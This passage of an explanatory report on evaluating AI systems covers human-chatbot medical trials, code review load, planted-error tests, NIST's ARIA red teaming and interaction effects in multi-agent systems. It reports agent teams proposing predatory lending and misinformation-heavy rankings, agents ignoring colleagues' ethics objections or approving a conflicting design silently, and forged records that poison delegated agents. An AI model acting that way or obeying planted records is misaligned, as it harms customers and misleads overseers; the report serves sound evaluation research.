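The people with chatbots did no better than the control group at choosing care and did worse at naming conditions. The odds of naming a relevant condition (the chance of naming one divided by the chance of not naming one) were 1.76 times as high in the control group. At that ratio, if a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have done so.

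The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between people and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, partly because people left out information. Of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and people added symptoms later in just seven of those 16.

More information was lost between the chatbots' replies and people's final answers. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Of the conditions that people finally listed, 38.7% were right, so people could barely pick out the good suggestions. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

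Some of the gap between models and people may come from the scoring. An answer counted as right if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, so longer answers had an advantage, and people listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The participants also weren't ill. Somebody with real symptoms might try harder than a volunteer earning £2.25, or might be too frightened to think clearly. But the control group did the task in the same circumstances and still named conditions more accurately than the people using models.

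### What the benchmark and the simulated patients missed

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were nearly always higher than those of people using the same model. The benchmark scores were also largely unrelated to the human results, so a hospital could not use them to predict which scenarios would cause trouble, even if it discounted them. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the questions while people using it scored below 20%.

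The simulated patients were closer to people on average, but they varied much less. Each combination of model and scenario had ten simulated patients, and in 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. Their scores also predicted poorly which scenarios people would find hard. If they had matched people, human scores would have been about 10 points higher on a scenario where simulated scores were 10 points higher. For level of care, human scores were only an estimated two to three points higher, and for naming conditions, the two sets of scores were unrelated. Ten scenarios per model is too few to measure this precisely, but even the upper ends of the 95% ranges for naming conditions were five points or less.

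### Whether newer models change the picture

The participants used these chatbots between August and October 2024, and current models are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether real users would do better with them. More medical knowledge could hardly help people name conditions, because the models alone already named them in 94.9% of cases. A model that asked better questions and explained its suggestions more clearly might help a lot, but only a test with people could confirm this.

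Experiments on other tasks suggest that combining people with AI is still difficult. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations (g = −0.23), where a standard deviation measures how widely scores spread.

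Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier review for generative AI in October 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*. They drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). If scores follow a bell curve, the second figure means that an average result from the combination would beat only about 36% of the better performer's results.

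That figure comes from 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The results also varied widely between experiments. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples. Combinations did better where people and AI handled different parts of a task, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other factors may explain this association.

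The shop can run an equivalent test at the refund desk by giving the same requests to the supervisor alone, the payments agent alone, and both together. It should look at the cost of the errors as well as their number. A supervisor who wrongly rejects a few $600 refunds may lower the average score but still be worth having if she stops a $5,000 fraud.

### What happens to review when output rises

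A test of an approver can go out of date when the system speeds up. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief asked its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, which he measured in pull requests. These are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the changes go into the product. The data covered 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

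By the end, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while 84% had an automated review, up from about 19%. The typical reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month but approved about twice as many pull requests without comment.

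Reviewers who approve changes without comment may have stopped paying attention, or they may have checked carefully and found nothing wrong. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. He and colleagues caution that many defects never lead to a reversal, and that developers may have used AI for safer changes. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI.

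Research on open-source projects also finds gaps in review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. The evidence on how much work each review takes is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human-written code. He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds at their company, but pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to approval and merging.

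### Testing an approver with planted errors

Evaluators can tell a careful supervisor from a careless one by planting errors, but not by counting approvals. Suppose the shop mixes 50 wrong requests with 950 valid ones in her queue over two weeks. The payment service has a list of the planted requests and blocks them, so no money is paid out if she approves one.

| | Wrong requests | Valid requests |
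|---|---|---|
| She rejects | 40 | 19 |
| She approves | 10 | 931 |

Her detection rate is 40 out of 50, or 80%, and her false-alarm rate is 19 out of 950, or 2%. Both rates are necessary because a supervisor who rejected every request would detect every error. If she rejected requests at random, the two rates would be about equal, so the gap between them measures how well she tells wrong requests from valid ones. With only 50 planted errors, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%.

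False alarms matter more when errors are rare. If 1% of ordinary requests are wrong, 1,000 requests contain ten wrong ones. At the same rates, she would stop eight of them but also reject about 20 valid refunds, so most of the customers she turned away would be honest. She might also do worse in ordinary work than in the test, because errors are five times as common in the test, which may keep her alert. Spreading the planted errors over more requests would be more realistic, but the test would take longer.

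The workload has to be realistic too. With 100 requests in an eight-hour day, the supervisor has 4.8 minutes for each, or 2.4 if the volume doubles. The shop should test her at the volume it expects after launch, on a Friday afternoon as well as a Tuesday morning, while she also does her other duties.

A correct rejection is useless if it comes too late. If the system releases payments automatically after an hour, a rejection after 70 minutes counts as a miss. The tester should record how long each decision takes and compare it with the time available to stop the payment.

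It also matters where the evidence of an error is. The agent's summary might give the wrong price, or it might look correct while the customer's original email shows that he never returned the camera. If the supervisor catches only the first kind of error, she is probably reading the summaries without opening the emails. Better training might not fix this if the link to the email is hard to find or she has two minutes per request.

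Errors planted in her queue can't show whether wrong requests reach it, so the tester should also plant errors in customers' emails, including a $900 claim like the one that never reached her. The shop can run the same tests on a reviewing agent, which might also approve requests without checking them.

The supervisor should know that some requests will be tests, but not which ones. Knowing this may make her more careful than usual, so the results may overstate how well she normally performs. Testing her in secret would avoid that problem, but it could destroy her trust in the shop. The shop should also promise not to use the results to discipline her, since otherwise she has a reason to reject anything doubtful.

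### Field tests and NIST's ARIA programme

In a field test, people use the system for ordinary purposes in realistic conditions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) combines field tests with other kinds of test in its ARIA programme. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme's pilot, in which five organisations submitted seven applications. Depending on the task, an application had to discuss television series without spoiling the plot, plan meals that suited a person's diet, or plan trips.

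The pilot had three levels of testing. Testers sent the applications a fixed set of prompts, red teamers tried to make them break their rules, and field testers used them for goals of their own, such as planning a real meal. NIST (2025) published example scores out of ten, where a higher score means more risk:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
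| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications, because each had a different task. Within each row, though, scores differed greatly between kinds of test. The television guide did worst with ordinary users, while the meal planner did worst on the fixed prompts. The overall score in each example equals the highest, and therefore worst, of the three scores, so a good field test result doesn't offset a bad result elsewhere.

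Experts and users also disagreed about the same field tests. The experts who read the meal planner's conversations gave it a risk score of 3.56, but the score from users' own answers was 2.03. Users were more critical than the experts of the television guide. An evaluator who relied on user satisfaction alone could miss problems that users don't notice.

ARIA does not certify products, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations. A separate draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), proposes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals. NIST invited comments on the draft until 6 October.

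### Immediate and longer-term effects

After each task, ARIA's field testers filled in a questionnaire about, for example, how likely they were to cook the recommended meal. Their answers measure an immediate effect, but can't show whether they cooked the meal, whether it made anybody ill, or whether they stopped checking ingredients after a month of good recipes.

The two kinds of effect can differ a lot in size. At the software company, He and colleagues estimated that developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. A one-month trial would have missed most of the gain and most of the extra load on reviewers. At the refund desk, the supervisor might grow less careful after approving 500 correct requests in a row, or she might learn which mistakes the agents tend to make. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled don't establish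 how working with AI affects people's skills in the long run.

The shop could repeat the planted-error test after one month and after six, using new errors each time. But if it also switched to a new model in the third month, it couldn't tell whether a change in the results came from the supervisor or from the requests. A study by He and colleagues had this problem. They tried to measure the effect of three model releases, but when they tested a made-up release date in August 2025, it appeared to have as large an effect. A shop with several supervisors could start them on the system in different months and compare each one's change with that of supervisors who had not started yet.

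### Who takes part in red teaming, and what it costs them

Security professionals know how attackers work, but they may not know which excuses refund fraudsters use. The shop's supervisor does, and members of the public will try things no employee would. Open events, such as the one at DEF CON in 2023, attract many people, but mostly those who enjoy attacking software. These events may not include an elderly customer who dictates her emails or one who writes in his third language.

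The choice of participants can also change the results of ordinary user tests. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people who do paid online tasks gained less from AI than other participants did. Bean and colleagues matched their groups to the UK population, but they recruited online and required everyone to speak English.

Testers also need to record failed attacks. ARIA's questionnaire for red teamers asks how many attacks they tried and how many succeeded. The two-week exercise with six agents lacked this record. The questionnaire also asks whether the testers caused any harm outside the planned scenario. The counts are self-reported, so the organisers should compare them with the logs.

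Red teaming can be unpleasant because testers who spend days getting a model to produce abuse have to read it all, and may have to write some too. People from a group that the abuse targets may be the best at recognising it and also the most upset by it. Organisers should warn testers before they agree to take part, let them skip topics or leave without losing pay, limit their hours, and give them somebody to talk to. The people who score the outputs need the same protection, since they may read more of the material than any single tester.

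Testing with harmless material can reduce the strain. In the ARIA pilot, television plot spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information, so red teamers could try to extract secrets without reading anything harmful. But an application might protect spoilers better or worse than it protects bank details. Someone still has to test with private or dangerous information, though a smaller and better-prepared group can do it.

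The targets of an exercise can suffer as well. If a red teamer phones the supervisor, pretends to be the owner and talks her into approving a refund, she may feel humiliated when she finds out. The shop should get her agreement to this kind of test beforehand, and afterwards ask why the call was convincing before blaming her.

### Real people or simulated users

Simulated users are cheap and fast, and they can't be harmed, but they can save less money than it seems. Paying the 1,298 people in the Oxford study £2.25 each cost only about £2,900. The seven doctors who prepared the scenarios and answers probably cost more, and a study with simulated patients would have needed them too. The saving is larger for tests with specialists, because two weeks of a supervisor's time costs much more than a short online task.

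The ethical case for simulation is strongest where mistakes could injure people. It would be wrong to send patients with real symptoms to a chatbot that might tell them to lie down during a brain haemorrhage. Bean and colleagues therefore used written scenarios, with informed consent and the approval of a university ethics committee. They suggest moving to more realistic conditions only once the models succeed with scenarios. But testing without people also raises an ethical problem, because customers or patients who never agreed to take part in a test will then be the first to discover a failure.

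Simulated users are a sensible first step for finding faults in the software. During the Oxford study, two of the models sometimes failed to answer in time, and the researchers had to replace 98 participants. A large simulated trial might have exposed the fault before anybody took part.

Before using simulated users to predict how people will behave, the evaluator should run some of the same scenarios with real people and compare the results. Newer models may imitate people better than GPT-4o did, but they need the same check. At the refund desk, simulated customers might include the order number in nearly every email, while real customers leave it out a third of the time. The shop can tell the simulator to match that rate, but it has to read real customers' emails to learn the rate.

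## Checking whether a failure comes from the interaction

A failed run at the refund desk, with real or simulated customers, shows that the desk can fail, but not that having three agents caused the failure. Suppose a customer attaches a forged letter from the courier, and the desk refunds a camera that never came back. If a single agent doing the whole job would accept the letter just as often, rearranging the agents wouldn't help, and the shop should change how it checks letters. To find out whether the interaction caused the failure, the evaluator has to change the interaction, run the system again and see whether the outcome changes.

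### Four cases to tell apart

An interaction effect is the part of a difference in outcome caused by components acting on one another. Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways that interaction can be involved in a failure, and each needs its own comparison.

| Case | What it means | At the refund desk | Comparison to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The failure is about as common without the interaction | Any agent would believe the forged letter | One agent doing the whole job |
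| Amplified | The failure can happen without the interaction, but the interaction makes it likelier or more harmful | The letter goes into the case file and misleads the other agents too | One agent doing the whole job, with a count of the harm as well as the failures |
| Created by combination | The failure appears only when components or steps combine | A $900 claim passes under the $500 limit as two requests | The separate parts, then the parts together |
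| Existing only between participants | What fails is a relation, which one agent can't have | Two reviewers who should judge independently copy each other | The same reviewers, with and without sight of each other's verdicts |

A test of whether one reviewer copies another's verdict has to keep both reviewers and change only what passes between them, because a single agent has no colleague to copy. Yang and colleagues cite a study of failures created by combination, which used attacks split into harmless-looking fragments. The researchers tested single fragments as well as the full set, which showed that the combination caused the damage.

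*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a mathematical argument that such failures can exist. It describes two agents that are each safe on every input but form an unsafe system, so even perfect tests of each agent alone can't guarantee that the combination is safe. It also treats the whole system as one bigger agent, so most results about single agents still apply to it. Like Rushby's argument, this one doesn't show how common such failures are.

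### One agent against three

Suppose the shop builds a second version of the desk in which one agent reads the email, looks up the order and issues the refund. It has the same language model, tools, $500 limit and supervisor as the original. The tester writes 200 emails that each claim more than $500 on one order, and sends all of them to both versions. These results are invented:

| Version | Runs | Unapproved large refunds | Rate |
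|---|---|---|---|
| Three agents, split handoffs | 200 | 18 | 9% |
| One agent | 200 | 2 | 1% |

The difference is 8 percentage points. To see how much of it could be luck, the tester calculates the standard error, which measures how far the difference would typically move if somebody repeated the experiment:

√(0.09 × 0.91 / 200 + 0.01 × 0.99 / 200) ≈ 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points.

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the result, from about 4 to 12 points, so luck alone is unlikely to explain the result. This calculation assumes the runs are independent. If the tester had sent ten emails twenty times each, one odd email could account for most of the failures, and the true uncertainty would be larger.

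Which case this is depends on how the single agent's two failures happened. If the agent also paid the items separately, the split handoffs amplified an existing weakness. If it ignored the limit and paid $900 at once, that is a different failure, and the combination may have created the split payments.

A fair comparison also has to account for differences other than the number of agents. A single agent that replaces three sees the whole email, follows longer instructions, sends fewer messages and may do less computing. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared the two designs on questions that require combining several facts, using three families of models. When both had the same reasoning budget, single agents did as well as teams or better. An evaluator who let the team reason for longer could therefore mistake the benefit of extra computing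 for a benefit of teamwork. Extra steps could also distort a comparison of failures, because errors compound.

Matching the computing used by a single agent and a team is difficult. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) counts everything the agents generate, including hidden reasoning, instructions to tools and messages to each other, and caps the total in every run. An earlier study by Kim and colleagues matched computing less strictly. The average reasoning budget was matched at about 4,800 tokens per trial, but the single agent took 7.2 turns and the centrally coordinated team took 27.7.

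The shop should give each version the same computing budget if it wants to know whether dividing the work causes the failure. To find out what would happen if it switched to one agent, it should instead let each version use as much computing as it normally would.

### Putting the whole order back

A narrower experiment keeps all three agents and changes only the handoff. In an ablation, engineers remove one part of a system to see what it contributed, and the same reasoning works when they restore something that was missing. Suppose every request now includes the complete order and all the customer's claims on it, and unapproved large refunds fall from 18 in 200 to 3 in 200.

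The failure rate fell by 7.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 12. Since the model, the agents and the route of the request stayed the same, the missing information probably caused most of the failures. The new rate is also close to the single agent's 2 failures in 200. But the interval for that comparison runs from about 2 points lower to 3 points higher, so dividing the work could still have a small effect.

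If there had been 17 failures after the change, the shop would have to look for another cause, perhaps an instruction to check each request separately. A fall to 9 would suggest more than one cause.

The longer request might also have helped by making the payments agent spend more time on each case. The tester could check this with a third version that adds the same amount of irrelevant text, such as the shop's opening hours. If the failures stop when the order is added but continue when the opening hours are added, the content made the difference. As in any test of the limit, the tester should also check that customers get the refunds they are owed.

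### Which single agent to compare with

Agents in a team often run on different models, so there may be several single agents to compare the team with. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) show how much this choice matters. They wrote 180 questions about invented facts, stored the answers in a set of files and added forged records that supported wrong answers. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, a lead agent running on Claude Opus 5 either read the files itself or had another agent read them. The table shows how many of the 180 responses followed the forged records.

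| Who read the files | One forged note | Several forged documents |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 alone | 1 | 1 |
| Haiku 4.5, a cheaper model, alone | 22 | 136 |
| Haiku 4.5, reporting to Opus 5 | 20 | 75 |
| Opus 5, reporting to Opus 5 | 0 | 0 |

When the team is compared with Opus 5 alone, the failure seems to appear only in the team, which is how the paper's subtitle describes it. When the team is compared with Haiku 4.5 alone, the failure turns out to come from Haiku 4.5, and Opus 5 prevented almost half of it in the right-hand column. An evaluator who tested only the strongest agent alone would attribute a weakness of the cheaper model to delegation.

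Wang and Mannby also conclude that the weaker reader is the main cause. Delegating to an equally strong agent caused no failures here, and neither did delegating to Haiku 4.5 when all the files were genuine. But the way a report arrived also had some effect. When agents received the same forged report word for word, they accepted it in 102 of 120 trials if it came as the result of a delegated task, and in 18 of 39 if it came as a message from a fellow agent.

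It was hard to give the reader and an agent working alone the same instructions, because the lead agent writes the reader's instructions itself. The reader may be asked to summarise the files, while the agent working alone has to choose between two answers. Wang and Mannby could give both the same instructions only in a simpler system they built themselves.

The finding also depends on the test. Each forgery contained two clues that a careful reader could notice. When Wang and Mannby removed the clues from one kind of forgery, Opus 5 accepted it in 175 of 180 trials when working alone and in 173 with a Haiku reader. That failure is plainly inherited from Opus 5, although it occurred in the same system.

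Systems with similar failure rates can also fail on different questions. Working alone with the forged note, Haiku 4.5 got 22 facts wrong. The team got only five of those wrong, but it also failed on 15 others. Each version answered each question once, so an evaluator would need repeated runs to tell which questions are reliably difficult and which failures were bad luck.

### Anthropic's comparison of teams and single agents

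Attackers planted the forgeries in that experiment, but teams can also fail when nobody attacks them. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicts with ethics. The study comes mainly from Anthropic, whose Claude models it tests.

Ten of the tasks are requests to a consultancy, based on conduct that US federal agencies had penalised. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentions that poorer customers and some minority communities bring in the most money through late fees and refinancing. This task is based on Countrywide Financial's $335 million settlement over discriminatory lending. The consultancy's agents have roles such as research director or cost specialist, and they email each other until one of them writes the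 final proposal.

The other two tasks are for a software team, in which a manager divides the work among programmers who approve each other's code. One is to recommend the 50 news articles that will attract the most views, from a collection in which false stories tend to be more popular. The other is to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

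Each single agent ran on the same model as the team it was compared with. In the consultancy tasks, Shen and colleagues also gave the single agent a list of roles and asked it to imagine the discussion, so that role-playing alone wouldn't explain a difference. They ran the consultancy tasks 15 times and the software tasks 50 times. They don't report giving the single agents and teams equal total computing, although they allowed the single programmer extra iterations.

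Every run received a business score and an ethics score between 0 and 1. Language models graded the consultancy's proposals, and the ethics grade measured how well a proposal fitted Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. For the software, Shen and colleagues ran the finished programs and measured either views and false stories or costs and missed cases of sepsis, depending on the program.

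With Claude Opus 4.1, teams on average scored higher on business and lower on ethics than single agents did. In response to the bank's request, for example, a single agent refused to target vulnerable borrowers and suggested more responsible loans. It scored 2 out of 7 for business and 7 out of 7 for ethics. A team proposed concentrating on postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and included paperwork to defend the policy to regulators. It scored 5.5 for business and 2.5 for ethics.

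### Taking out the refusals

A refusal gets the top ethics score, and single agents refused more often. Their higher ethics scores could therefore mean only that they decline more work. Shen and colleagues checked this by removing every refusal, including proposals that ignored the request and offered something else. In the consultancy tasks, the ethics gap shrank from 2.92 to 2.27 points on the original 1 to 7 scale, so about 78% of it remained.

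Removing refusals creates a different problem, because if single agents refuse the worst requests, their remaining proposals answer milder ones, while the team's proposals still cover all the requests. Comparing single agents and teams within one task reduces this problem, and the gap remained. On a task about growing a social media app, for example, single agents averaged 6.53 and teams 3.41.

The refusals may also be part of the interaction effect. In the teams, agents willing to do the work stopped emailing those who refused, so a refusal was less likely to reach the final proposal. An evaluator should therefore report both the 2.92-point gap, which reflects what a client would receive, and the 2.27-point gap, which reflects how the proposals differ when both designs produce one.

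### How far to trust the graders

Language models that grade proposals might reward cautious wording or favour text like their own. Shen and colleagues averaged the scores given by seven models from different companies, reworded the grading instructions, and had the models summarise each proposal before scoring it to reduce the advantage of longer ones. They also had people rate 74 of the proposals. These raters didn't know whether a team had written a proposal, and were told to judge what would happen if a company carried it out, regardless of how carefully it was worded.

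| Average ethics rating, from 0 to 1 | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| People | 0.72 | 0.38 |

Human raters also found a large gap, 0.34 compared with the models' 0.43. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.566 (1 would mean that they ranked the proposals in the same order), so the models' score for any one proposal is only a rough guide. An average can still be accurate if the errors are random, but not if the graders consistently misjudge the way teams write.

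The human check was limited too. The raters were members of the public with no special knowledge of ethics or law. Only one person rated each proposal, so nobody knows how often two raters would have agreed. Each rater saw only two or three of the tasks, so it is hard to tell whether low ratings came from a harsh rater or from a task that produces bad proposals.

For the business grade, graders had to judge whether a proposal solves the client's problem or switches to an easier or more ethical one. A single agent that offers the bank a responsible alternative therefore loses business points for the same choice that earns it ethics points. This means the business and ethics gaps in the consultancy tasks are partly the same finding, and adding raters wouldn't fix that. The software tasks needed no graders, and with Opus 4.1 the teams also had higher business scores and lower ethics scores there,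 although the gaps were smaller.

### Two explanations from the transcripts

Shen and colleagues read the transcripts and found two patterns. One came from dividing the work. A manager gave each agent a narrow job, and any ethical limit that the manager didn't write into the job tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, while those that prepared financial projections or searched the web didn't. The refund desk loses the customer's full claim in much the same way when a handoff contains only "pay $450".

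In the other pattern, agents who noticed a problem failed to correct those who didn't. Some consultancy agents raised ethical concerns by email, and their colleagues ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In the software team, one agent devised a ranking that favoured misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had built a more balanced ranking itself, but approved the first agent's without mentioning the conflict.

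In one news run, a team promised in its documentation to reduce misinformation, but its code ranked articles higher when they seemed more likely to be false. False stories made up 88% of its recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. This could have been an ordinary programming mistake, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that poor coordination can look like bad values. The two problems would need different remedies. Testing the finished ranking would catch a programming mistake but might not stop a team from choosing more views over accuracy.

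Both patterns are plausible, but reading transcripts can't establish how much of the gap either one causes. Shen and colleagues also tried 90 consultancy teams with different sizes, roles and lines of contact, and found that the gap didn't depend strongly on the structure, so one bad arrangement is less likely to explain the result. To test the two patterns directly, researchers could give every agent the client's full request and the ethical limits, change nothing else, and see how much of the gap disappears. Shen and colleagues mention in their introduction that adding reviewers didn't close the gap in some experiments, but they don't present the results.

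### Whether a better model closes the gap

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. They wanted to know whether the upgrade reduced the difference between teams and single agents or just raised everyone's ethics scores. For this they used a regression, a formula fitted to the results:

score = baseline + β₁ × team + β₂ × newer + β₃ × (team × newer).

"Team" is 1 for a team and 0 for a single agent, and "newer" is 1 for Opus 4.5 and 0 for Opus 4.1. The gap between teams and single agents is β₁ with the old model and β₁ + β₃ with the new one. The coefficient β₂ is the improvement a single agent gets from the upgrade. Statisticians call the last part of the formula an interaction term, meaning an interaction between two factors in the experiment, not between agents. It shows whether the effect of working as a team depends on the model.

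In the consultancy tasks, the coefficients for ethics were β₁ = −0.483, β₂ = 0.066 and β₃ = 0.438. If a single agent with the old model scores *b*, a team with the old model scores *b* − 0.483, a single agent with the new model scores *b* + 0.066, and a team with the new model scores *b* + 0.021. With the new model, the team's score minus the single agent's is therefore 0.021 − 0.066 = −0.045. The table gives this difference for each kind of task.

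| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendation | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

The upgrade nearly closed the gap in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, but it also removed most of the teams' business advantage. In news recommendation, it raised the ethics scores of both teams and single agents by 0.213, so the gap stayed at 0.142. A developer who compared only the old team with the new one would have seen a clear improvement and missed that a single agent still scored higher.

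The consultancy result may reflect the upper limit of the scoring scale, although Shen and colleagues read it as evidence that the upgrade acted specifically on the problems of teams. In the sample that people rated, the models' average score for single agents was already 0.85, so it could rise by only 0.15. If that is typical, even an upgrade that made every agent more ethical would mostly raise the teams' scores. Averages can also hide rare bad results. With Opus 4.5, teams still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores on two consultancy tasks, one about a car plant and the other about an election.

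The gap was mostly absent in OpenAI's models. With GPT-4.1, single agents also scored low on ethics, so a team had little room to do worse. With GPT-5-mini, single agents did much better on business. Its agents also often failed to send emails in the right format, which makes its teams a poor test of what happens when agents can communicate reliably.

Claude's constitution may also be the wrong standard for another company's models. Shen and colleagues therefore built a second grader from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave. Scores from this grader differed in only some tasks, such as by 1.4 points for the bank and 0.3 for valuing an acquisition. It isn't known whether OpenAI trains these models to follow the document. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that a model that behaves well alone can behave worse in a team, by an amount that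 depends on the model and the task.

### What existing benchmarks compare

Few published evaluations include a comparison that could isolate an interaction effect. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main purpose is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems:

| What the evaluation needed | Works that needed it | Works that had it |
|---|---|---|
| A comparison with a single agent, to separate inherited from amplified failures | 21 | 6 |
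| A change in the relation under study, where a single agent would be no use as a comparison | 36 | 12 |

The two groups overlap because one work can test several effects. The counts depend on how the auditors classified each work. In their detailed list, they mark eight works as having a matched single-agent comparison, but in the text they count six among the 21.

An evaluation without the right comparison can still show that an attack works on the system under test, which may be all the owner needs to know. Of the 44 works, 39 compared at least two conditions, such as a team with and without a defence. Such a comparison can show whether the defence helps, but not whether a single agent would have had the same problem.

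Yang and colleagues cite MESA as an example of changing a relation. MESA removes or masks links between agents to see which matter most for security. Tests of this kind can change the links, but usually not the set of agents. Membership was fixed in 42 of the 44 works, and the other two allowed only limited creation of new agents under one administrator. These evaluations therefore provide little evidence about failures that begin when an unknown agent joins. Effects that spread through large groups also need separate tests.

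### Why attack success rates don't compare

Thirteen of the 44 works calculate an attack success rate, but they don't all count the same thing, so a rate of 60% may describe different events in two benchmarks. At the refund desk, the choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose 12 attacks in 100 succeed against the team of three agents and 10 in 100 succeed against a single agent. If the team exchanges 12 messages per run and the single agent handles three, the success rate per message is 1% for the team and 3.3% for the single agent, which makes the team look safer even though it gives away more money.

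Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, compare attack success rates to survival rates in medicine. A new drug isn't shown to be better because more patients survive two years on it than survive three years on the old one. They argue that a meaningful comparison requires the underlying quantities to be comparable, with matching definitions of the attacker's goals, resources and success, and the measurements to capture those quantities accurately.

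Success rates from two studies that allow different numbers of attempts are hard to compare, even when both report the number, because the rate after one attempt doesn't determine the rate after several. Suppose two systems each face 100 harmful requests, and 10% of first attempts succeed against each system. Against system A, every request has a 10% chance of success on each attempt. Against system B, ten requests always succeed and the other 90 never do. After ten independent attempts at each request, the attacker has succeeded at least once with about 65% of the requests to A (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65) but still only 10% of those to B.

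In an experiment with 100 harmful requests, Chouldechova and colleagues found a related pattern when they varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. The average success rate for single attempts stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the chance of success began to vary much more from one request to another.

The judge's accuracy matters too. If 20% of attacks succeed against each of two systems, but the judge misses half the successes against one of them because its answers are harder to read, the measured success rates will be 20% and 10%. Running more attacks would only make the evaluator more confident in a difference that doesn't exist.

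Yang and colleagues recommend putting the unit in the metric's name, as in "success rate per run" or "per message". They also suggest measuring each stage when the claim is about how an attack spreads, since an overall rate doesn't show how far the blocked attacks got.

### Why a trace doesn't prove a cause

A trace records what happened in a run, including each message, tool call and change to stored notes. It shows that the payments agent read a note and then issued a refund, but the agent might have issued the refund without reading the note. In the audit by Yang and colleagues, 20 of the 44 evaluations used full traces, and only one of those 20 explicitly recorded which events depended on which. Yang and colleagues want evaluators to graph these dependencies and then test the suspected path, because even a correct graph doesn't prove that changing one event would have changed the outcome.

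Wang and Mannby's experiment shows how a convincing trace can mislead. With several forged documents, the weaker reader's report sometimes mentioned that the forgery lacked a proper source. The team gave the forged answer in 54 of 84 trials (64%) when the report left this warning out, and in 21 of 96 (22%) when the report included it. Although this gap is large, it doesn't establish that the missing warning caused the failures, because the reader chose what to put in each report, and reports without a warning may also have differed in other ways. With the single forged note, the rates were 16 of 125 (13%) without the warning and 4 of 55 (7%) with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

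Wang and Mannby also noticed that, with several forged documents, the lead agent averaged 3.2 turns when it delegated and 6.3 when it didn't. They hypothesize that delegation may have removed its opportunity to check the original record. The test they describe, which they haven't run, is to keep the delegation, force or forbid one check of the original record, and see whether the failures change.

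Replay is a way to run such tests on a single failure. The tester saves the state of a run just before the suspected cause takes effect, then restarts it many times with and without one change. Suppose the shop does this for a $900 claim, just before the payments agent reads the second $450 request. The trace also shows that the agent had just read a note describing the customer as a regular who dislikes waiting. In these invented results, each version runs 50 times:

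| What the tester changes | Runs in which the agent pays the second $450 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 44 |
| Deletes the note about the customer | 43 |
| Adds that the request is part of a $900 claim | 4 |

The note came right before the payment but made almost no difference. The tester needs the unchanged runs because the agent's behavior varies, and in six of them it didn't pay. Without them, the tester might delete the note, see one run end well and conclude that the note had caused the failure.

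Replay also holds everything before the restart fixed. But if the shop added the whole claim to each request, the intake agent might write its requests differently and customers might respond to the new decisions. So the shop has to run the changed desk from the beginning, with new emails, to measure how often the failure happens.

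## Testing how groups of agents behave over time

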